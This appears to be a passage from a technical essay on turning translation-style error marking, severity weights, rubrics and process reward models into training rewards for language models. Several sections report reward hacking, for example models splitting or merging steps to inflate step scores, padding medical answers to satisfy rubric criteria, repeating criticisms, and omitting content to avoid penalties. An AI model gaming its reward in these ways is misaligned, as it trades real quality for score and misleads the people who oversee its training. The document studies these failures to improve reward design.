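They also collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX scored the shorter version higher 56.4% of the time when translating out of English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to mark errors, did so only 40.6% of the time. Length bias can go either way, so a developer has to test each metric for it before using that metric as a reward.

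### Saying less

A model can avoid every penalty by writing nothing that could be wrong. Suppose the letter about the frail father could include a sentence on pension rules that has a 10% chance of containing a major error. Including the sentence loses the model 0.5 points on average, while leaving it out loses none. Training on penalties alone teaches the model to leave it out, even if the woman needs the information.

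If the sentence also earns 1 point for covering the subject, the severity weight determines how confident the model must be before including it. With a weight of 5, including it raises the expected reward only if the chance of an error is below 20%. With the MQM 2.0 weight of 25 for a critical error, the chance must be below 4%. That caution may be right for a drug dose, but it would make a model useless for advice on where to live.

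In translation, this temptation is weaker, because annotators mark omissions too.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw the effect in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest precision, the share of its claims that a web search supported. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

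By contrast, reinforcement learning with a reward for precision reached 69.7% precision and raised the number of correct facts to 30.0. The formula may explain the increase in facts, because it divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. A single true claim earns 0.5, while 49 true claims earn 0.98, so adding true claims raises the reward. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of cases, partly because some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

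### Severity judged by a model

If a model grades the errors during training and rates one kind as less severe than it is, the penalty will be too small every time that error occurs.

*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how 25 university students and four language models rated Chinese descriptions of pictures on a scale from 0 to 100. Each description contained one planted error about a person's age or gender, or about the type or colour of their clothing. The students saw some descriptions next to the picture and others next to a correct description.

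The students judged gender errors most harshly, followed by errors of colour, age and clothing type. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also penalised gender errors most, but they penalised colour errors only lightly. On average, the students scored colour errors 16 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o scored the two about the same. A fourth model, Doubao, ranked the errors much as people did but often made little distinction between them.

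DeepSeek-V3's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' when both worked from text alone, the highest of the four models. It still penalised colour errors too lightly, so a model's scores can correlate well with people's overall and still be biased about one kind of error. The study was small, with eight pictures in the main experiment, and these models are no longer current. Human judgements of severity also vary, since people in an earlier experiment of the same type judged colour errors the worst.

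A developer can run a similar test before training. People and the grading model would rate texts that each contain one planted error, and the developer would compare the people's scores with the model's for each type of error.

### How models exploit step scores and rubrics

A model in training can exploit the formula that combines severity grades into a reward, even when the grades are accurate. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found this in *ScalePRM* when they used a process reward model to train another model on mathematics.

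In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the process reward model called correct. The model being trained learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If three of four steps are right, the share is 75%, but splitting those three into 19 raises it to 95% without fixing the mistake. Another version divided the step rewards by the number of steps. This removed the reason to add steps but gave the model a reason to merge them, and it put its whole solution into a single step.

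A model can also learn to produce what a particular scorer rates highly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a model on the product of its step scores. The scores rose quickly, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. On a set of hard problems, the trained model's solutions averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training and 0.03 from a different one.

Models that learn to find errors can exploit their rewards too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to produce far too many criticisms. When the researchers also rewarded precision, the model began repeating the same criticism after longer training, so they told the judge to check for repetition first.

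Most rubrics encourage a model to say more, whereas penalties for errors encourage it to say less. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the criteria for 500 requests and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on claims being true. This imbalance may explain why judges without the rubrics preferred the original model to the trained one.

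*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline in quality to adding up criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore gain reward by replacing its most important advice with a brief mention of another relevant item.

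The trained model behaved accordingly. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor in text.

### Dividing by length and capping penalties

Dividing penalties by length works best when something outside the model determines how long the text should be, as a source text does for a translation. *Penalizing Length* normalized for length while training MetricX, and the metric's scores no longer fell simply because a translation was longer. For an open-ended answer, the model chooses the length, so the developer also needs a way to discourage padding.

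Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several changes to the medical training. In the table, coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training. A language model scored both out of 100.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
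| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness, though no version came close to the untrained model. This is a reason not to spend too much effort on the exact severity weights, since a sum lets small gains make up for a serious failure whatever the weights are.

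A failure clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the credit for its group. Translation buyers who reject any text with a critical error apply the same principle. The rule should cover only a few faults that people can recognize reliably, because each false alarm would cancel credit for good work.

Capping the penalty for each error at 5 points prevents a long span from adding 30. Capping the total is riskier because it can remove the incentive to improve a very bad answer. The MQM limit of 25 points per segment makes sense for annotators, but under it a sixth major error adds no penalty. If all eight sampled letters reach the limit, they receive the same penalty, so the training algorithm can't rank them.

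### Crediting content and checking the whole answer

Credit for required content gives the model an incentive to say something. Suppose a request calls for six pieces of information, each worth 2 points of reward. The table extends the earlier example, assuming that the 100-word answer covers two of the six pieces and the 600-word answer covers all of them. The last column shows the credit minus the total penalties.

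| Answer | Minor errors | Required points covered | Summed penalty | Penalty per 100 words | Credit minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 words | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, padded to 600 words | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 600 useful words | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 9 |

Both ways of counting penalties favour the empty one-line reply. Adding credit for content puts the useful 600-word answer first, but padding doesn't affect the score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that addresses padding by combining a checklist of facts prepared for each question with a length penalty and a score for general quality.

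The credit has to be for content that the request needs. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the number of correct facts, whatever they were about. They also tried having a language model judge whether the new answer as a whole was better than the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct facts per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
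| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and whole-answer check | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the credit for facts | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the number of facts improved both factual measures but made the answers less helpful. The whole-answer check reversed this loss of helpfulness and lowered precision by less than two points. When the reward for facts was large enough, the answers became less helpful again despite the check. Chen and colleagues used no human raters, but the judge in their final evaluation was a different, stronger model than the one used in training.

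The whole-answer check can also take priority over the local scores instead of adding to them. Agrawal and colleagues train on final answers alone when some sampled solutions are right and others wrong, and use step scores only when every solution fails. On the MATH-500 test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% when trained on step scores alone, 39.8% when trained on final answers and 41.6% under this rule. With a 7-billion-parameter model, all three results were between 61% and 63%, so the rule matters most when the step scores would otherwise seriously harm training.

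For the letter, a judge's preference between whole letters could replace the known answer, although a model can exploit that preference too. The preference would determine the ranking when one letter is clearly better, and marked errors would break near-ties.

Developers also need to watch for exploitation during training, because the reward may keep rising while it happens. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a total rubric score can increase while the scores for some aspects of quality fall, so it helps to track each aspect separately. It also helps to compare the training judge with a stronger one, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. *Rubric Dropout* makes this comparison every 20 training steps, using requests unlike those in the training data.

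## Whether a marked passage is a step in a process

Translation annotators mark faults in a finished text, while process supervision evaluates the steps that produced it. When a model translates word by word, without a plan or a draft, marking the text is nearly the same as evaluating the process. As Feng and colleagues point out, each translation decision then corresponds directly to a token, so a wrong word in the text also shows where the model went wrong.

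A marked passage is no longer the same thing as a step once a model does work that the reader doesn't see. The models in *PAMT* reason before they translate, so they may choose a bad term long before writing it. An agent that produces a research report may plan, search, take notes, draft and revise, but its reader usually judges only the report.

### One bad decision, three faulty passages

Suppose a hilly town asks a model for a report on electric buses. Each bus travels 250 km a day and would have a 300 kWh battery. On the town's hills it would use 1.5 kWh per km, but while planning the report the model decides to use a figure from a flat city, 1 kWh per km. It does everything else correctly. It calculates a range of 300 km, when the true range is 200 km, and the report makes three false statements:

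- Each bus can finish its day on a single charge.
- The town needs no chargers along the routes.
- Electricity will cost £50 per bus per day. (At 20p per kWh, the true cost is £75.)

| Scheme | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | The whole report, through one low score |
| Error marking, with 5 points for a major error | The three false statements, for 15 points in total |
| Process supervision | The decision to use the flat city's figure |

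The town council needs the marks because someone has to correct all three statements. The marks are less useful for training, because each statement follows correctly from the figure in the model's notes. A model trained to avoid such statements may learn to contradict its notes or leave out its conclusions. The total deduction also depends on how often the mistake appears in the report. A report that mentioned only the range would lose 5 points for the same bad decision.

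A training algorithm can assign some of the blame for an error to earlier steps. In *PAMT*, the reward for each token includes the rewards for all later steps, so a penalty late in the reasoning also lowers the reward for the plan and for the sound steps in between.

Marks on the finished text can also miss a bad step. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) analyses 2,790 runs by research agents, with error spans marked in the agents' working. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained an error in the process. If the town had been flat, the model's failure to check the terrain would have done no harm, and a reader of the report would have had nothing to mark.

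### Labelling the steps after a mistake

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses the term "propagation hallucination" for later actions that build on earlier false content. An annotator who labels the model's working needs a rule for such steps. The table applies three rules to the bus report, with an unrelated error added at the end.

| Step | Stop at the first error | Mark each step independently | Repair before continuing |
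|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan sections on range, charging and cost | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Choose the flat city's figure | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong; the annotator changes it to 1.5 kWh |
| 3. Calculate the range | No label | Correct | Correct, and now 200 km |
| 4. Decide whether the routes need chargers | No label | Correct | Correct, and now yes |
| 5. Calculate the daily cost | No label | Correct | Correct, and now £75 |
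| 6. Copy the size of the fleet as 42 buses instead of 24 | No label | Wrong | Wrong; the annotator changes it to 24 |

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error partly to keep their experiment fair, since labels on later steps would have increased the information advantage of process supervision. Stopping there also kept the cost of labelling down. A developer who only wants useful labels doesn't need to keep that comparison fair, and in the bus report, stopping at the first error leaves the wrong fleet size unmarked.

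In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) marked steps in biological protocols, which are ordered instructions for laboratory experiments. Protocols resemble open-ended tasks because a reviewer usually has to judge them before anyone has run the experiment, and because a protocol can differ from a reference without being wrong. They marked each step independently, so an error in one step did not automatically make later steps wrong. They gave each faulty step one of four labels, for an unsuitable operation, an unsuitable material, an invalid value, or a condition that earlier steps should have established but did not.

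Steps with an unmet condition were the hardest for the trained model to detect. It found 49% of them, with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for unsuitable operations. Even a scheme that labels steps separately therefore requires an understanding of how they depend on each other. The test provides little evidence about long chains of errors, because only 32 of its 2,649 protocols contained more than one faulty step.

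Independent marking identifies the source of the error in the bus report, but it labels steps 3 to 5 correct even though their results are false. This is reasonable if the aim is to teach the model to calculate, but someone who used the labels to check the report would miss the false results.

### Repairing each step in ToolComp

Annotators can avoid the problem by correcting mistakes before they affect later steps. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) did this for 485 tasks that require a model to combine tools such as a search engine, a calculator and a source of stock prices. The model first proposes a plan, which an annotator checks and corrects. It then works one step at a time, writing its reasoning, choosing a tool and specifying the input. If any of these is wrong, the annotator rewrites it before the model continues.

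The resulting 1,731 step labels don't include mistakes inherited from earlier steps, and each repair also supplies a better alternative to the faulty step. But annotators have to work alongside the model, so they can't use this method on finished transcripts. The method also doesn't show what the model would have done after its own mistake. On an open-ended task, an annotator may "repair" a reasonable plan into one they prefer.

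For training, the researchers replaced the annotator with GPT-4o on separate tasks. They then trained reward models to choose the best of 30 attempts at each *ToolComp* task. With attempts from an 8-billion-parameter model, the process reward model chose a correct attempt 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. With attempts from a fine-tuned version of the same model, the process reward model's lead fell to 11 points.

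The size of the labelled unit made a large difference. A process reward model trained on whole steps, including what the tool returned, chose correctly 60.3% of the time for the fine-tuned model. One trained on separate labels for the reasoning, tool and input within each step did so 49.5% of the time. Nath and colleagues suggest that the more detailed labels were noisier and left the reward model less freedom to learn what makes a step good.

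They also compared ways of turning step scores into a score for the whole attempt.

| Score for the whole attempt | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.1% |

Averaging the step scores or taking the lowest penalises an attempt for a mistake even if the model later recovers, and multiplying them favours short attempts. The highest score often comes from a late step, when the model is close to a right answer. Using the highest score works for tasks with checkable answers, but it would be dangerous for the bus report, where a report based on the wrong figure could score highly because of one well-executed calculation.

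### Error propagation and error cessation

Models that reason at length often detect their own mistakes, which makes stopping at the first error a bigger problem. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three existing process reward models on mathematics solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some solutions contained no errors, and others contained a mistake that the model then corrected. The table shows how often each reward model classified the solutions as correct.

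| Process reward model | Solutions without errors | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

The researchers therefore labelled every step, using two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

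In the bus report, steps 3 to 5 are labelled wrong because of error propagation, although the model calculates correctly in each. If the model then noticed the hills and switched to the right figure, that step would be labelled correct, and so would the calculations that followed. These labels show whether the work is correct at each point, but not which steps the model performed badly, because a sound calculation from a bad figure gets the same label as the decision to use that figure.

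Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 apply the rules and trained a process reward model on 1.7 million labels. The reward model classified steps with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. When it chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a MATH test set, it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative.

Much of the benefit may come from getting more labels out of each solution. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one model on all the steps and another only on the steps up to the first error, but gave the second model more solutions so that both had the same number of labels. Both models chose correctly 79.2% of the time on MATH. On a harder competition, the model trained on all the steps scored 23.3% and the other 16.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

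Researchers disagree about how to label a mistake that the model later corrects. *OPV* (2025), a method for checking long solutions, instructs its judge to count the step as correct if the revision is sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instructs its judge to count it as incorrect, because the step still contained an error. *OPV*'s rule makes sense for deciding whether to accept a finished solution, but it is risky for assigning rewards. If each correct step earned 1 point, making a mistake and correcting it would earn 2, while getting the step right the first time would earn 1.

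### Rewarding useful reflection in R²-Write

In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied process rewards to open-ended writing. They began by comparing models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 86.8 to 96.4 on a MATH test, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench. They found that models used the reasoning to plan their writing but seldom to check or revise it.

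To teach this habit, the researchers had one model write an answer and another criticize it. The first model then restated the criticism as its own thoughts and revised the answer, and the researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 3,000 examples that included these reflections, and then used reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, a language model reads the reasoning and extracts each passage in which the writer checks the request, reviews its draft or finds a fault. It then applies three tests:

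- The problem is real and worth fixing.
- The proposed revision fits the criteria written for the request.
- The final answer carries out the revision.

In one of the researchers' examples, the writer is planning a shopping centre's anniversary and notices that a celebrity appearance and a light show overlap in the same plaza, so it moves the light show to the evening. The overlap is real, the new time resolves it and the final schedule includes the change, so a reflection like this would pass.

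A passage earns +1 if it passes all three tests and −1 otherwise, and the reflection reward is the average. A judge also compares the final answer with a strong reference answer, giving 1 for a better answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. If the answer at least ties, the total is

reward = 0.25 × answer reward + 0.75 × reflection reward

If the answer is worse than the reference, the total is 0 regardless of the reflections. This prevents a model from being rewarded for impressive self-criticism that leads to a poor answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the risk with a very small model trained on mathematics. With step rewards alone, its reasoning often looked plausible line by line but contradicted itself. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight raised a measure of valid reasoning from 0.22 to 0.60.

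The table works out the reward for an answer with four reflections.

| Answer compared with the reference | Reflections that pass | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 4 | 1 |
| Tied | 4 | 0.875 |
| Better | 3 | 0.625 |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 |
| Worse | 4 | 0 |

Under this formula, an answer that beats the reference but has fewer than a third of its reflections pass scores lower than an answer that loses to the reference. Among acceptable answers, the reflections also matter more than the result, so a tie with four good reflections scores higher than a win with three. A developer could avoid the first problem by setting a minimum total of 0 for acceptable answers.

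Training with the reflection reward still gave the best results. The table shows WritingBench scores (out of 100), research report quality (out of 10), and accuracy on DiscoX, a test of translating long specialist texts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | Research reports | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 5.98 | 18.8 |
| Imitation of the revised answers only | 76.7 | 6.60 | 20.1 |
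| Imitation with reflections | 80.7 | 7.19 | 22.7 |
| The same, then answer reward | 82.2 | 7.46 | 23.2 |
| The same, then answer and reflection rewards | 83.8 | 7.80 | 23.5 |

Adding the reflection reward also made the reasoning about 20% shorter than with the answer reward alone, probably because pointless self-criticism now lowered the reward. Its direct effect on quality was a modest 1.6 points on WritingBench, and the translations became slightly less fluent. Learning to reflect by imitation improved quality more. Models scored all three tests, so it is uncertain how much human readers would notice the improvement.

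The three tests depend on a judge's opinion of what is worth fixing, but the only answer key they need is the reference used for comparison. The third is unusually easy to check because the judge only has to see whether the planned change appears in the answer.

### Marking the work instead of the report

Liu and colleagues' reflections are both marked passages and steps, because the marks fall on the model's working. Marking the working is the main change error marking needs when a model does more than write its answer from beginning to end. An annotator can still start from the finished report, where faults are easiest to see, but should then trace each fault back to the step that caused it. In the bus report, the three false statements would all trace back to step 2, and the developer would penalise that step once. Adding up penalty points for every passage, as in translation, therefore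 doesn't suit this kind of task.

Severity grades remain useful, but the harm from a bad step depends on what the model builds on it, whereas a translation error is major if it may mislead the reader where it appears. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found that missed checks and settling too early on one answer were less common than other faults but were more often associated with failure. An annotator who grades a step without seeing the rest of the work could easily call such a fault minor.

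MQM annotators read the whole document, and that practice carries over to judging steps. When Shao and colleagues' model judged each step without the complete protocol, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Marking errors as narrowly as possible seems less suitable, because whole steps worked much better in *ToolComp*. A narrow mark can still show a person what to repair, even if the reward applies to the whole step.

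The case for error categories is weaker. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) proposes identifying the type of error in a mathematical step before scoring the step. But in Shao and colleagues' experiment, training without type labels lowered the F1 for finding faulty steps by less than one point. Error categories for steps, too, seem more useful for diagnosis than for rewards.

Many useful steps don't correct an error. Liu and colleagues classified the reflections that improved answers on WritingBench. About 70% added detail, clarity or depth, 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% brought the text closer to the request. For research reports, the share that corrected facts or logic was higher, at 35%. A scheme that only marks faults in the working would give the model no credit for most of the reflections that improved its writing.

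All of this also assumes that the written reasoning records how the model reached its answer. *PAMT* acknowledges that its step rewards cannot be applied to reasoning the model doesn't write down. If the model chose the flat city's figure without writing that down, an annotator would find three false statements but no written step that caused them.

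## Where error marking fails for general assistant answers

Even when a model writes an answer straight through, with no hidden work behind it, marks on the text can miss most of what is wrong with a piece of advice. Here is a short version of the letter to the woman whose frail father might move into her flat against her husband's wishes:

1. It is natural to worry about your father as he grows less steady on his feet.
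2. Having him with you will let you see how he is every day.
3. You could begin with a three-month trial stay.
4. A grab rail in the bathroom would make your flat safer for him.
5. Families who live together grow closer.
6. Remember to take some time for yourself as well.

An annotator who checks this letter as if it were a translation will find little to mark. The grammar is sound, and only sentence 5 makes a doubtful claim, perhaps a minor error worth 1 point. But the letter treats the move as settled and never mentions the husband's objection, which makes her decision hard.

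### Claims with no source to check them against

Translation annotators can check each phrase against the source text. The woman didn't say whether families who live together grow closer, so nobody can tell from her request whether sentence 5 is correct.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, gave annotators a separate category for claims they couldn't check. The texts were hotel highlights, short advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description. Crowd workers compared 496 highlights with the descriptions and marked three kinds of error. Incorrect statements, which contradict the description, appeared in 7% of highlights. Misleading statements, which take information out of context, appeared in 19%, and "non-checkable" claims, which aren't in the description, appeared in 20%.

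That category makes sense for hotels, because a highlight shouldn't state facts that the description lacks. But the woman asking for advice hopes to read something she doesn't already know. If an annotator checks the answer only against her request, the useful suggestion of a grab rail and the platitude about families are equally non-checkable. A developer could narrow the category to factual claims that an annotator can't confirm by searching the web. Such claims should still carry a smaller penalty than false ones, since some of them will be true.

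Annotators may also mark a claim as unsupported because they didn't find the support. In a study by Schmidtová and colleagues, only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and when experts re-examined 60 of the marks, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. Annotators of advice could easily make this mistake more often, because they would have the whole web to search instead of one description.

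A request can contain errors of its own. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapted error marking from translation to general questions. Experts in seven subjects marked errors in two answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4, to each of 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They also marked the questions, and about 40% of those on technology and economics rested on a false assumption. An MQM annotator doesn't penalise a translator for an error in the source, but an adviser ought to correct an error in the request. If the woman had written that care homes accept only people who can't walk, a letter that ignored her mistake would contain no faulty passage to mark.

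Annotators could avoid these difficulties by marking only false claims and broken instructions, which they can check against outside evidence or the request itself. Yu and colleagues tested part of this idea in *HARPO*, which penalises unsupported passages and rewards good writing separately. But marking only these errors would miss most of what is wrong with the letter, and probably with many other answers. Sachdeva and colleagues found that both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored well on factual accuracy and relevance, but worse on completeness and on the usefulness of their examples and links.

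### Missing content has no span

The letter's main fault is an omission, and translation annotators rely on the source to identify omissions. Sachdeva and colleagues' experts had no source, so they marked incompleteness in the answer itself. About 36% of these marks covered a phrase, 35% a sentence and 30% several sentences. In one answer about trademarks and copyright, an expert marked a sentence saying that copyright protects content. The sentence is true, but the expert objected that the answer didn't explain how many kinds of creative work copyright covers. A training method that makes marked text less likely would therefore discourage a true statement.

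Sometimes an expert marked a whole answer as incomplete. To train a model that finds such faults, the researchers labelled every sentence in the answer incomplete. In the letter, leaving out the husband would count against all six sentences, including the one about the grab rail.

The trained model learned only part of the experts' judgement. For 37% of the errors it chose the same sentence as the expert, for 24% a neighbouring sentence and for 39% an unrelated one. Some of the disagreement probably arises because a missing point could fit equally well in several places in an answer.

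The researchers had another model revise answers using this model's comments. The table shows the share of answers in which an automatic checker found errors. ELI5 and ASQA are other collections of questions that call for long answers.

| Feedback to the revising model | Experts' questions | ELI5 | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 19.6% | 22.9% | 34.8% |
| A request to improve the answer | 1.3% | 10.1% | 20.9% |
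| A request for a more complete and accurate answer | 1.3% | 6.1% | 18.7% |
| Comments on particular sentences | 0.7% | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| The experts' own marks | 2.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Comments on particular sentences gave the best results, but a general request for a more complete and accurate answer produced most of the improvement. The experts' own marks did no better than the general request, although the test on their questions used only about 50 answers. Human judges preferred answers revised with sentence-level comments to the originals in 84% of comparisons on average. The judges didn't compare these answers with ones revised after the general request, so their preference doesn't show that locating the faults helped.

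Omissions matter most in health advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) made them countable by specifying in advance what a response should include. It uses 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice, and lists the actions a physician might plausibly take in each. Specialists rated every action for how far its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious those harms could be. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action that the specialists rated appropriate.

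The main models tested made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Advising the physician to do nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of those models had. Yet an annotator who only marks faulty text would give an empty reply a perfect score.

*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the harm from what a medical answer omits separately from the harm in what it recommends, using a language model as the scorer. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while the highest average for harmful recommendations was 0.61. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and only 0.09 for harmful recommendations, so it would look almost harmless if judged only by marked passages.

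A developer could draw up the same kind of list for the letter, with actions such as asking the father what he wants and finding out why the husband objects. But the medical study needed 12,747 ratings for its 100 cases, or about 127 per case. Its specialists also largely agreed on which medical actions were appropriate, while experts on family life might not agree on the actions for the letter. The number of omissions also depends on the list, because the more actions the experts call necessary, the more the model can omit.

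### Finding errors and choosing the better text

A list of actions isn't the only way to give omissions a place. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, did it by adding steps that contain no text. Their process reward model checks notes that a language model writes from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. They concentrated on the part of the note that gives the doctor's assessment and plan, and divided it as follows:

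| Step | Labelled wrong if |
|---|---|
| The name of each medical problem | The name is faulty |
| Each sentence about the problem | The sentence is faulty |
| Completeness of the entry for that problem | Something is missing from the entry |
| Completeness of the whole note | Something is missing from the note |
| End of the note | The note contains any error at all |

The completeness steps stop the model from favouring short notes that leave things out. In one example, a note on a neck injury omits the scan the doctor ordered, and its completeness step gets a score of 0.11, where 1 would mean certainly correct.

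To make training data, the researchers started from notes they treated as correct and had Gemini 1.5 Pro write faulty versions of individual steps. Some gave a false detail, such as the wrong medicine, some introduced something the conversation never mentioned, and others were too vague to help. A program replaced the original steps with these. It also deleted sentences or whole problems to create omissions, so the researchers knew what was missing. They could do this because the conversation determines what belongs in the note, much as a source text does for a translation. The letter has no source, and there is no complete version of it to delete from.

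The trained model found the unaltered note among faulty versions in 98.8% of cases, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test was fairly easy because the researchers made its faulty notes the same way as those in the training data, which contained nearly five planted errors on average. When choosing among three notes, the model picked the one physicians preferred in 56.2% of 80 cases, compared with 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 33% for guessing. The model's lead over Gemini was five cases.

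Getting better at finding errors didn't reliably make the model better at predicting preferences. One version found the unaltered note 97.5% of the time but the preferred note only 43.8% of the time. Another found the unaltered note less often (91.2%) but the preferred note much more often (55.0%). Wang and colleagues then had physicians compare the notes that different versions selected from 2,000 candidates. Both abilities led to better selections, but predicting preferences appeared to matter more.

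Preferences matter because error marks can't rank two answers that contain no errors. Suppose the model writes the woman a second letter that says, "Your husband may mind losing the only quiet room more than he minds your father, so ask him which it is before you discuss dates." Most readers would find this letter more useful than one about grab rails. If neither contains an error, both get a penalty of 0, so training can't favour the better one.

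Error marking may even give the duller letter a higher score. The sentence about the quiet room is the other letter's best idea, but it is a guess about the husband based only on his wife's request. A strict annotator could mark it as unsupported and deduct a point.

Annotators could mark merits as well as faults, and an insight is easier to underline than an omission. But CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted far fewer passages they liked than passages they disliked. In *Text2Grad*, training on both good and poor passages improved answers, but the comparisons didn't separate the effect of praise from that of criticism. Marking merits also brings back the problem of choosing weights, since someone has to decide how many clichés one good idea makes up for.

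### Faults that belong to the whole text

The letter reads like a leaflet. It discusses a trial stay before considering whether the father should move, and its tone is cheerful throughout, taking no account of the conflict at home. An annotator could mark sentence 3 as too early or sentence 6 as glib, but both sentences would be fine in a different letter.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge "slop", a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define the term, and derived a set of categories from the replies. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some by people and some by AI, and short AI answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text as a whole was slop, then marked faulty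 passages by category. All three judged the same 55 texts, so the researchers could measure agreement.

The editors tended to mark the same places, with 64% to 80% of marked passages overlapping, depending on the pair. But they didn't agree on which texts were bad. Cohen's kappa for the overall verdict was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs, about what chance would produce.

Editors can mark the same faults in the letter and still disagree about how much those faults matter. Three editors might all underline sentences 5 and 6 as filler. One might then call the letter bad because a third of it is empty, another might accept it because the filler does no harm, and the third might object to something else.

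The overlap figures somewhat overstate how much the editors agreed, because an editor who marks a lot of text will overlap with others more easily. One editor marked 12.6 passages per news article and another only 3.7. The marks were still related to overall quality, since the number of marked passages had a correlation of 0.63 with the verdict that a text was slop across all the texts.

Agreement also varied by category. The table adds Gwet's AC₁, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but is less affected when a label is rare.

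| Category | Typical fault | AC₁ | Kappa | Texts with this mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or invented information | 0.75 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Bias | A missing or unsuitable point of view | 0.73 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Density | Many words with little content | 0.55 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Coherence | Ideas that don't follow from each other | 0.51 | 0.11 | 51% |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the purpose | 0.24 | 0.17 | 69% |
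| Tone | A voice that doesn't suit the occasion | 0.24 | 0.01 | 71% |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 | 75% |

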